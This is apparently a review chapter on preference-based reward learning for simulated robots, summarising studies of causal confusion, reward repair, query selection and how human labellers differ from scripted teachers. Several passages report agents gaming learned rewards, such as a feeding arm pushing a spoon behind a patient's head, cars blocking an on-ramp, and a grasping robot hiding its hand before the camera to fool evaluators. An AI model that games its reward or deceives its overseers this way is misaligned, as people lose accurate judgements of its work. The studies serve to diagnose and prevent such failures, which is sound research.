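In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a particular spot on a person's arm. To get behaviour ranging from good to bad, they took a policy trained on the true reward and made anywhere from none to all of its actions random. An oracle then compared every pair of complete trajectories. With 324 trajectories, that made 52,326 comparisons.

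The table shows results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the total that the learned reward assigns to the robot's own policy and to a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned total, own policy | Learned total, true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 | 3 |
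| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 | 10 |

The last two columns show that the failing policy earns more of the learned reward than the successful one on all three tasks. The robot therefore failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because the policy learner got stuck, which can also cause failure.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In Itch Scratching, the robot kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. The Feeding robot moved the spoon into the patient's head and even behind it.

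The Feeding robot's true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in either direction. The network instead learned to minimise the signed difference in position, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. If x is the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at zero, the true reward is −|x| and the learned reward is −x. These are equal in front of the face, so the two rewards agree on every comparison there. With the spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20. Every successful trajectory in the data approached from the front, and no trajectory went behind the head, so both rewards fit the labels equally well.

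A person would need 58 hours to answer 52,326 comparisons at four seconds each. But an oracle's answers are consistent, so about 2,400 well-chosen comparisons would be enough to rank 324 trajectories, and the ranking determines all the other answers.

Adding trajectories helped on some tasks. As the dataset grew from 40 trajectories to 120 and then 324, success on Feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, but success on Itch Scratching stayed at or below about 1%. Success on Reacher rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true return worsened from −13 to −43. The policy trained on the true reward averaged −5.6.

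Tien and colleagues also tested Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and found a misidentified reward only with the smallest dataset. They attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the network receives directly. Walking and running tasks are common in tests with scripted teachers, and they may be less prone to this error than most tasks.

### Distractors, label noise and missing inputs

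The Reacher network received 13 numbers, but only five affected the true reward: the position of the arm's tip relative to the target and the torques at the two joints. The other eight, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features, described joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left in more distractors, and improved dramatically when they removed them all.

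The spinning came from a slight positive weight on joint speed. This can matter a lot because the policy can push a feature far beyond its range in the training data. If the network wrongly adds a reward of 0.01 per step for each unit of speed, and the recorded speeds never exceed 5, the error is at most 0.05 per step and changes few predictions. A policy that spins at a speed of 100 collects an extra reward of 1 per step.

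Removing distractors did not help on Feeding, because the signed distance comes from an input that the true reward uses. Removing them also requires someone who already knows which inputs matter, and that person may be almost able to write the reward by hand.

Removing inputs can also do harm. When Tien and colleagues removed the number of food particles from the reward network's inputs, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the patient's mouth without keeping any food on it.

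In the label-noise experiments, a stochastic teacher mislabelled only 2.7% of the medium dataset and 2.9% of the large one, but the robot did worse with the large noisy dataset than with the medium one. On the Feeding task, noise and distractors together greatly reduced performance.

Random errors average out only if the data cover the behaviour that matters, and these data did not. To fit wrong labels on close pairs, a network may rely on an irrelevant input that happens to differ between them, though the experiments do not show that this was the cause.

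Tien and colleagues then measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance called EPIC that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. On the training data, the Feeding reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from an oracle (0.136 against 0.165), but on the behaviour that the robot reached during policy training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). In another pair of rewards, enlarging the reward network also reduced the distance on the training data (from 0.233 to 0.210) but increased it on the policy's behaviour (from 0.598 to 0.707). So someone who used the training data to choose between two reward networks could easily pick the worse one.

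### Biased answers, chance correlations and missing behaviour

A wrong reward can come from a teacher who consistently prefers the wrong thing, from a feature that happens to correlate with the true reward, or from behaviour the teacher never saw, and the remedies for these causes differ.

| Source of the wrong reward | More labels of the same kind | Cleaner labels | Better-chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
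| Biased answers | Reinforce the error | Help only if they come from someone without the bias | Rarely help, because the same teacher answers |
| Chance correlation | Help if new clips break the pattern | Help a little | Help if some recorded clips break the pattern |
| Missing behaviour | Do not help | Do not help | Help only if the robot produces new behaviour |

If the teacher's answers are biased, a reward network that fits them perfectly learns the wrong reward. The vision-language model that ranked a visible ball above one hidden inside the goal would probably do the same in held-out labels, so a reward network that had learned this bias would score well on them. Detecting the bias requires evidence other than the teacher's labels, such as readings from a sensor in the goal.

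Chance correlations can mislead the robot even when an oracle supplies the labels. In some of Tien and colleagues' experiments with linear rewards, the robot applied some force to the patient in every successful Feeding trajectory, and in most failures it dropped the food without touching anyone. The learned reward gave force a large weight, and the robot pressed the spoon against the patient's head and body. A single comparison between gentle feeding and a hard push to the chest would be evidence against that weight, if the recorded data include such a push.

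A rule for picking pairs from the recorded data can solve the problem only if the data contain at least one counterexample to the learned reward. Otherwise, the behaviour needed to expose the error is missing. A designer usually can't tell whether the data contain a counterexample, because recognising one requires already suspecting the feature that the reward wrongly relies on.

### Finding the pair that separates two explanations

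Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied rewards learned entirely from recorded behaviour. They use "reward confusion" for a network's reliance on a feature that only correlates with the reward. Their benchmark has six tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. The water is calm when an agent reaches the goal and stays there, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. In another task, the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys are yellow during training but can be any colour at test time.

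The IMPEC method builds a ranking instead of collecting separate pairs. It chooses the trajectory whose place in the ranking would provide the most information about the reward network's weights, then finds that place through comparisons that each rule out about half of the remaining positions. Placing a trajectory among 63 others takes about six answers and produces 63 labels, because its position implies how it compares with each of the others.

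On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return over five runs was 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Standard preference learning averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Its returns varied so much because some runs learned the right goal and others learned the spurious one. IMPEC had the highest average on five of the six tasks, and all methods did badly on the sixth. But the evidence is weak, with p-values of up to 0.1.

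IMPEC could also be fragile with an imperfect teacher. If a trajectory belongs at the top of the ranking but the teacher wrongly prefers the middle trajectory in the first comparison, the search continues in the lower half. The trajectory then ends up below 32 others that it should rank above, so one wrong answer produces 32 wrong labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and kept the noise low in their experiments.

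They also tested choosing ordinary pairs by information gain or volume removal, and often could not distinguish the results from the baseline. On the simplest task, information gain averaged 7.3 and the baseline 12.9. One possible reason is that information gain depends on the robot estimating its own uncertainty accurately. The value of query 1 from the earlier example drops from 0.71 bits to 0.17 if the robot is already 95% sure of one of the two hypotheses. The robot will then probably ask about something else, even if the hypothesis it favours is wrong.

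Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this kind of unwarranted confidence in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, but people rarely attend to everything when demonstrating a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. A robot that assumes the demonstrations reflect everything the person cares about may conclude that closeness to people does not matter.

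The program sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It finds the neglected ones from the variation in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. It then revises its beliefs about the reward weights by keeping what it learned about the well-taught features, discarding what it learned about the neglected ones, and assuming that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Choosing queries by information gain now leads to pairs that differ in the neglected features, because the uncertainty is about their weights.

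In simulation, this method scored 13.0% higher than standard active querying after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one configuration. The program can also tell the person which features to concentrate on. In a study with 12 people, the edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and using both improved it more.

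However, the study gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so it skipped the step most likely to go wrong. Explanations also have a drawback. When only one feature was neglected in the simulations, explained queries helped at first, but results later declined. A person who looks only at the distance between the mug and the human gives no information about how much that distance matters compared with the laptop. One participant was unsure how to prioritise the named feature over the others.

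For a reward like Reacher's, setting irrelevant weights near zero would have much the same effect as removing the distractors. It would not help the Feeding robot, whose error involved a clearly relevant feature.

### Asking about the current policy

Optimising the robot's policy can reveal counterexamples to the learned reward that nobody thought of. Training moves the policy towards whatever the learned reward overrates, so if the next queries come from the current policy, the teacher sees the overrated behaviour. On Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning policy a total of 45 and the successful policy 3. An oracle comparing the two would prefer the successful policy, contradicting a nearly certain prediction. The loss would be about 42, and the label would affect the network's training about as strongly as any label can.

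When all the labels come before policy training, this correction never happens. The Pong player that learned to prolong rallies forever was trained this way. Its labels came from a program that read the true reward, so label errors cannot explain the failure. An untrained Pong player presumably loses most points, which would give the reward network many examples of losing and few of winning. Even when labels arrived throughout training, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network for Atari games on only the latest 3,000, so that older labels would not outweigh the newest ones.

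Querying the current policy catches behaviour that the learned reward rates too highly, but not good behaviour that it rates as poor, because the policy avoids that behaviour and the teacher never sees it. The choice of clips to compare also matters. When both clips show a spinning arm, the teacher can say which spin is less bad, but the label doesn't show whether spinning is better than reaching.

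Tien and colleagues found that repeated querying did not solve the problem. After training a reward and a policy on the original data, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy and had an oracle compare them with each other and with all the original trajectories. They then briefly retrained the reward and the policy, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Even with the smallest original dataset, each round would have added 445 labels. Accuracy on held-out labels stayed very high, but the policy still performed poorly.

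The comparisons included expert trajectories, so the lack of a good alternative cannot be the explanation. Each correction may have just led the policy to another overrated behaviour, or the retraining may have been too brief. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

They also tried to keep the policy's behaviour close to the reward's training data. They trained a second network to distinguish the two and used it to penalise the policy for straying. The result was worse than with no penalty. The second network stayed fixed during policy training, and the policy apparently learned to exploit its mistakes as well as the reward's.

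### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* had more success with repeated queries, on different tasks and from a different starting point. Its method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts with a reward that a person has written by hand and learns a correction g:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

In each round, the program trains a policy on the repaired reward and asks the teacher to compare that policy's trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, perhaps an older controller. This gives the teacher a contrast that would be missing if both trajectories came from the same policy that exploits the reward.

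A label alone doesn't determine how to repair the reward. If the hand-written reward gives an exploiting trajectory 10 and a reference trajectory 6, but the teacher prefers the reference, the network could fix the ranking by subtracting more than 4 from the exploit or adding more than 4 to the reference. Adding is risky because the reference policy may be mediocre, and the robot would learn to copy its faults. PBRR therefore penalises changes to the preferred trajectory's total reward, which pushes the network to lower the other trajectory's total. Where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, PBRR penalises changes to both totals. These penalties shrink over the rounds, in case the hand-written reward is too low somewhere rather than too high.

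All four test tasks have known exploits. For example, the traffic task rewards the average speed of vehicles on a motorway, and a fleet of self-driving cars can raise it by blocking the on-ramp so that no one else can join. Over three runs per task, PBRR matched or beat every alternative by the end of training. On all tasks but traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. One alternative, the residual-reward method of Cao and colleagues, also learns a correction but compares trajectories from the current policy with each other. It performed poorly even with many labels, which supports comparing against a reference.

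PBRR still worked well when the reference policy was random. It also comes with a proof that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. However, the proof assumes a teacher who makes no errors and compares every possible pair, and it guarantees little when the reference is random. In the glucose task, where the policy doses insulin for a diabetic patient, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse. Evidently the reward still contained an error that the policy had not exploited while the teacher was answering questions.

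### Imagined behaviour in imagined surroundings

Waiting for the policy to exploit a wrong reward means first training the policy on that reward. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead plans what the robot would do under each reward it still considers possible.

1. It samples many possible sets of reward weights from its current beliefs and keeps a varied subset.
2. For each set, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct.
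3. It scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain.
4. It repeats the first three steps in different simulated surroundings, with a search procedure proposing which to try next, and asks about the best pair it finds.

In the Feeding task, step 2 could produce a trajectory with the spoon behind the head before any robot had learned to put it there. If the robot's hypotheses included both distance and signed distance, planning for signed distance would produce that trajectory, and the teacher would reject it. This would work only if signed distance were among the hypotheses, however, and Tung and colleagues assume a weighted sum of features that someone has already chosen.

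A robot's surroundings limit which preferences it can learn. A delivery robot cannot learn whether its user minds it crossing grass if no route on the map includes grass. CRED can turn a paved path into a grassy one and ask again. In other tasks, it changes the wind or moves the objects on a table.

Tung and colleagues score a learned reward by its correlation with the true reward over a grid of feature values. This is stricter than testing on held-out labels because the grid includes combinations the robot may not have encountered. Their method, CRED, reached a correlation of 0.998 on a lunar landing task, 0.979 on a table-top task and 0.906 on delivery navigation. A baseline stopped improving at about 0.6 when it kept the same surroundings and drew its queries from the policy that was best under the robot's average belief. Asking about the current policy is evidently not enough when the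 relevant choices don't arise in those surroundings.

In one study, 25 people each answered six queries per task for each method. The median correlation for CRED was 0.97 on the table-top task and 0.78 on navigation. With random trajectories in randomly altered surroundings, the medians were 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table-top task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's queries easier to answer. CRED's drawback is computing time, because it has to plan separately for every candidate setting.

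Imagined trajectories also let people judge unsafe behaviour without a physical robot performing it. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated clips because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would make the arm safe, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite other work from 2026 which found that rewards learned from such data overrate the behaviour people reject.

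### Faults that a scripted teacher cannot miss

Most of these experiments rely on the teacher recognising bad behaviour when the robot shows it. A scripted teacher always has the information to do so, because it computes the true reward from the simulator's internal state. In the Feeding task, that reward counts the food particles in the patient's mouth and on the floor and includes the force on the patient's body. A person watching a video might notice spilled food but would have trouble judging how hard the spoon was pressing.

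One task used to test PBRR was designed around this kind of deception. The robot has to water tomatoes, but if it steps on a sprinkler square, all the tomatoes look watered when they are not. The scripted teacher knows which ones are wet and ranks this behavior lower. A person who saw only the picture would probably prefer it, and querying the current policy would then reinforce the exploit.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a similar failure with human teachers in 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A scripted teacher with access to the object's position and the contact forces could have rejected every such clip. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to give the evaluators the visual cues they had lacked.

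## How human labellers differ from scripted teachers

Robots trained on human labels have sometimes performed better than the same robots trained on a scripted teacher's labels, and sometimes worse. A scripted teacher bases its answers on the benchmark's reward, while a person watches two videos and judges which robot is doing better, based on how they understand the task from the instructions and videos.

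### Training the same robot on both kinds of label

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic ones in 2017. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as effective as synthetic labels to equally effective. On many of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. They suggest that mistakes, disagreement between contractors labelling the same run, and the uneven rate at which contractors worked may have caused the gap.

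In two cases, human labels led to more ground-truth reward than scripted teachers' labels because the people did not follow that reward exactly. The contractors who taught Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The ground-truth reward already included a bonus for standing upright, but the human labels were more effective. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration rarely leads to passing another car, so the ground-truth reward gives a beginner little to learn from. People gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

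Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, made a larger comparison, using recorded behaviour. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves, and a script also labelled pairs by total reward. They then trained three kinds of reward network. The standard one scores each step separately. The second, an LSTM, takes earlier steps into account. The third, their own Preference Transformer, does this too and also gives some moments more weight than others. The table shows average scores over eight runs. In the first two rows, a score of 100 matches an expert, and the last row shows success rates.

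| Tasks | Standard, script | Standard, people | LSTM, script | LSTM, people | Preference Transformer, script | Preference Transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26 | 20 | 39 | 24 | 50 | 49 |
| Hopper and Walker | 80 | 62 | 86 | 71 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 77% | 73% | 73% | 69% | 78% | 75% |

The standard network and the Preference Transformer perform about equally well on Hopper and Walker with scripted labels, but the Preference Transformer is 21 points ahead with human labels. Most of that lead comes from one Hopper dataset, where the standard network's score fell from 63 with scripted labels to 12 with human labels, with a standard deviation of 30.

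In AntMaze, a simulated ant has to walk through a maze to a goal. The Preference Transformer's average scores there are almost the same with human and scripted labels, but there are large differences in opposite directions on individual datasets. On one dataset from the large maze, it scored 42.4 with human labels and 23.1 with scripted ones. On the other, it scored 19.6 with human labels and 44.5 with scripted ones. These gaps are much larger than the spread between runs, but all eight runs used the same labels, so a different set of labelled pairs might have given a different result.

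In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained policies on the Preference Transformer's learned reward with two algorithms, CQL and IQL. They found a drop in the other direction. When scripted labels replaced human ones, scores fell sharply with CQL but hardly changed with IQL. The effect of the labels therefore depended on the policy algorithm, even though the reward network was of the same kind.

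The results also vary between laboratories. An and colleagues reused the human labels for Hopper and Walker and trained with IQL, as Kim and colleagues had. On the lower-quality datasets, they scored 60 on Hopper and 43 on Walker, compared with Kim and colleagues' 85 and 71. These differences are as large as many of those between human and scripted teachers. An and colleagues left out AntMaze because of what they call a crucial bug in its implementation.

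### The ant that was walking the wrong way

Kim and colleagues also checked how often their own answers matched the script's, and describe the disagreement as quite high on every task. Their examples show why. If one ant starts three metres from the goal and ends four metres away, while another goes from seven metres to five, a script that rewards closeness picks the first because it is nearer throughout the clip, but a person prefers the second because the first is walking away from the goal.

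In another pair, the script preferred the ant nearer the goal even though it had flipped over. It also preferred a Walker clip in which the robot was falling. (The benchmark's AntMaze reward is zero except near the goal, so the script in these examples apparently used a finer measure of distance.)

The labelling instructions account for some of this disagreement. They told the labeller to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to it than the other ant. For Walker, they said to mark down a robot that was about to fall or walked on one leg. The labeller was to compare how far the robots had moved only if the two clips were almost tied. A program with access to the robot's orientation and heading could follow most of these rules. The disagreement is therefore partly due to differences between two written definitions of the task, not just differences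 between people and programs.

In the PEBBLE experiments, a Walker trained on the benchmark's reward learned to walk on one leg, while one trained on human comparisons learned a more natural gait using both. An oracle teacher would have accepted the one-legged gait because its labels come from the benchmark reward.

### Is a disagreement an error?

The highest measured disagreement comes from a small trial in *RIME*, in which five students with no knowledge of robotics taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips. The researchers told them only the goal. Each student gave 100 labels to a robot trained with RIME and 100 to one trained with PEBBLE, without knowing which clips came from which. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. Even so, the RIME robots learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed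 PEBBLE.

This result would be hard to explain if the students had flipped 40% of their labels at random. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 100 such labels are about as informative as four perfect ones. In RIME's simulated tests, random flips at that rate made the method fail on Cheetah even with 10,000 labels. Cheetah is a different task, so the comparison is loose, but the students' answers must have contained much more information than a 40% error rate suggests.

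The disagreements may have been mostly about pairs in which neither clip looked much like a backflip, where wrong labels tend to do little harm. Or the students may have had a consistent idea of a good backflip that differed from the experts' formula, which is itself only a guess at what a backflip should look like. Carelessness probably played a part too, since each student spent about five minutes labelling, or 1.5 seconds per pair if that time covers both robots.

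Repeating questions would help to separate these explanations, which the agreement rate alone cannot do. If a student gives the same answer twice and the other students agree, the formula is more likely to be wrong than the student. If the student's answers differ, the pair may be too close to rank or the student may not be paying attention.

It also depends heavily on what the labellers know, as three of the trials show.

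| Trial | Labellers | What they knew | Agreement with the reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY, on Walker | The researchers | The terms of the true reward, in order of priority | 87% or 67%, depending on how the program chose pairs |
| Preference Transformer | The researchers | Written rules that differ from the benchmark reward | Low on every task |
| RIME, on Hopper | Five students | Only the goal | About 60% |

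These trials also differ in other ways, including their tasks and pairs, so the figures cannot be used to rank the labellers by skill. The labellers with the highest agreement were the ones who had read a description of the formula.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The script's preference for a falling Walker points to a problem with short clips. Most of the reward lost in a fall is lost after the clip ends, so the clip's total reward barely reflects the fall. A person watching the same clip can see what is about to happen.

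Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the robot's decisions were. They measure this by regret, the reward that the robot gave up by not acting in the best possible way. Let V\*(s) be the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V\*(start of clip) − (reward collected in the clip + V\*(end of clip)).

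The probability that a person prefers clip A is then

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of total reward.

Their first example is a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal. Two clips each last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2, and the standard model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Both clips start five steps from the goal, where V\* is −5. In the first, the robot walks towards the goal and ends three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, it walks away and ends seven steps from the goal, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. The AntMaze disagreement has the same structure.

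In a second example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. Another car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

The regret model also changes the answer for the pair of Walker clips used earlier to compare B-Pref's teachers. Clip A shows a good walk that ends in a trip and has a total of 3.0. Clip B shows a bad start that ends in a good walk and has a total of 2.7. Suppose the best policy earns 1 point per step when walking steadily and loses 2 points in all when it has to recover from a stumble. In clip A, the robot could have earned 5, but it earned 3 and ended in a stumble that will lose it 2 more, so its regret is 4. In clip B, the robot started in a stumble, so it could have earned only 3. It earned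 2.7, so its regret is 0.3. The oracle picks A, but a regret-based teacher would pick B 98% of the time. The myopic teacher also picks B, but only because it gives late steps more weight.

When outcomes involve luck, the full version of the formula judges each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues think people can judge by either the expected or the actual result, and that training or the design of the labelling interface can influence which they use.

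### Testing the regret model on people

To test the model, Knox and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge clips of a delivery van moving on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 or 2 points per step depending on the road surface, gained 1 for a coin and lost 1 for a roadblock. The researchers presented the points as dollars and had each person drive the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

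After removing the data of people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the van whose position had improved more (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which total reward alone cannot explain.

The regret model also predicted held-out answers better. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. A model that always gave its favoured answer a 74% chance, and was right 74% of the time, would have a loss of about 0.57. At 69%, the loss would be about 0.62. Both models leave a lot of human behaviour unexplained, although some of the loss is unavoidable because each answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under both.

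When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from these answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal driver more often than the total-reward model did from small sets of 18 to 90 answers. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs it produced drivers worse than one that moved at random.

Tasks that can end early cause part of the total-reward model's trouble. Comparisons of total reward do not determine the reward's zero point, so a learner cannot tell −1 per step from +1 per step. The best policy is to reach the goal quickly if each step earns −1, but to avoid it forever if each step earns +1. Robot benchmarks usually avoid this problem by giving every attempt the same length, so the regret model's advantage might be smaller there.

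The model is also harder to use. A learner needs V\* for every reward function it considers, and finding V\* normally means solving the whole task again. Knox and colleagues avoid this by calculating in advance how much of each reward feature a set of policies would collect. They can then quickly approximate V\* for any new feature weights, using the policies that do best under those weights. This worked for a grid task and a reward with six features. Their experiments did not include neural reward networks or robots with many joints.

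The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions. This is plausible for a van on a map but less so for a robot arm with seven joints. The people in this study had also just learned the exact reward and practised the task, which someone labelling a household robot's behaviour would not have done.

### Moments that stand out

Another explanation is that people pay more attention to some moments than to others. The standard model counts every step equally, and Myopic's weights depend only on a step's position in the clip. Kim and colleagues let the weights depend on what happens. Their network predicts preferences from

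Σ w_t · r̂_t,

where r̂_t is a reward based on everything in the clip up to step t, and w_t is the weight of that step. The weights depend on the whole clip and sum to 1, so an important moment takes weight away from the others. On AntMaze clips, the weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

These are the moments a person would probably notice. But the Preference Transformer also beat the standard network on AntMaze when the labels came from a script that counted every step equally. Its lead was 24 points with scripted labels and 29 with human labels. Much of the advantage on that task must therefore come from something else, perhaps the network's memory of earlier steps.

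A reward model needs memory to capture some of the things people want. Kim and colleagues used 300 human labels to teach Hopper to do a double backflip in each jump. A network that scored each step separately failed to learn it, because a robot in mid-air looks much the same on its first rotation as on its second.

### What people miss on video

People also overlook things. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved a can from a table to a bin. They then showed each person a recording of their screen and asked what they had been thinking.

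One participant did not notice the can lightly hitting the table. Several could not judge how hard the robot gripped or how much power it used, and said they would have considered these if they had known them. Some thought specialised robotics measures, such as the tilt of the arm, didn't matter.

The labellers' standards also changed as they worked. One man first thought that knocking the can over was among the worst mistakes, because the robot would not be able to pick it up again. Then he saw the robot pick up a fallen can, and he gave knocks a lower priority. His early and late answers could contradict each other even though each was reasonable when he gave it. A learner that fits one fixed reward to all his answers would have to treat some of them as errors.

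Most participants ranked their criteria and put either safety or efficiency first. The Preference Transformer instructions give a similar order and use distance only to break near-ties. In a weighted sum, though, enough extra distance can always make up for a fault elsewhere. A reward network can imitate a strict order by giving a fault a very large penalty, but only if the labels include pairs in which a robot with the fault travels much further.

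Participants took an average of 15.4 minutes to compare 36 pairs, or about 26 seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who compared short clips, needed at most a fifth of that time. Some participants became bored and tired, and one called the work "incredibly tedious", whereas a scripted teacher's error rate does not rise as it answers more questions.

Lyu and colleagues designed a labelling tool to reduce these problems. It marks collisions and other key moments in the videos and shows measurements that are unusual for the task. It starts with pairs that differ in obvious ways, so people see the range of behaviour before they judge fine differences. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair and suggests a rest if the answer has changed.

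In a test with 42 people, who each labelled 105 pairs, those using the tool were more consistent than those using an ordinary interface. They also took longer per label, but their mental workload did not rise significantly. More consistent labels are not necessarily better, because someone who misses the same collision twice is still consistent. The tool may also influence what people care about by drawing their attention to whatever is unusual.

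### Different people want different things

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a fast gait and 40% prefer a careful one. If a researcher pools their answers and treats the majority as correct, 40% of the labels look like errors, although nobody has made a mistake. A filter like RIME's might then discard the minority's labels as noise.

Conflicts of this kind may also be why none of Zhou and Biyik's five methods predicted held-out crowd-sourced answers well. *RIME* avoided the problem by training a separate robot for each student. Scripted teachers avoid it too, because they usually all answer according to the same reward function.

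Researchers also choose labellers in ways that make people look more alike. Kim and colleagues did their own labelling because they expected crowd-sourced answers to be noisy and thought control tasks needed experts. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep in the task. Both choices are sensible for testing a method, but the results then apply to informed people who broadly agree about the task.

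### Fitting a simulated teacher to human answers

B-Pref uses hand-chosen settings for its simulated teachers. A researcher could instead estimate these settings by collecting human answers on a task with a known reward, finding the value of β that makes those answers most probable, and checking the model's predictions on answers held back from the fit. The fitted model can then label as many new pairs as an experiment needs.

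Before comparing the losses of the total-reward and regret models, Knox and colleagues fitted a scaling factor for the reward in each, which is the same as fitting β. Even with the best β for each, the total-reward model gave worse predictions than the regret model, so the form of the model matters as well as its settings. A teacher fitted to total reward would also remain indifferent between a van approaching its destination and one driving away.

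A researcher could also fit the teacher's other settings to data on people's refusals and mistakes, as Wu and colleagues did for vision-language models. The fitted teacher would still reproduce only the patterns its designers thought to include. Its settings might not transfer to other tasks either, since people who judge a van on a map for a few minutes may behave differently when they watch a robot arm for an hour.

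### What only a program can supply

Despite these differences, it would be impractical to do without scripted teachers. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) tested whether it helps to first train the reward network to assign low rewards to random behaviour. They added this step to four preference-learning algorithms and ran each algorithm on each of nine tasks five times with the step and five times without it, for a total of 360 training runs, each needing its own answers from a teacher. The step significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 comparisons and never significantly harmed it.

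Muslimani and Taylor tested their method with simulated teachers and then with 16 people. They describe simulated teachers as efficient and controlled, but argue that tests with real people are essential, partly because algorithms have performed differently with the two. They used the simulated runs to show where the method helped and the user study to check that it also worked with human answers.

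The control that a scripted teacher gives researchers is as valuable as its speed. RIME raised a script's error rate in steps to find the point at which its method fails. People cannot make mistakes at a chosen rate, let alone produce margin noise. Another laboratory can also run the same script years later, when the original labellers will have moved on or changed their minds.

Scripts could help explain why people's labels lead to different results. A teacher that judges by regret, one that cannot detect contact forces, and one that changes its priorities after 50 clips would each be a fairly short program. Training the same robot with each would show which human trait affects learning most, and which ones a method has to handle before anyone spends hours labelling clips for it.
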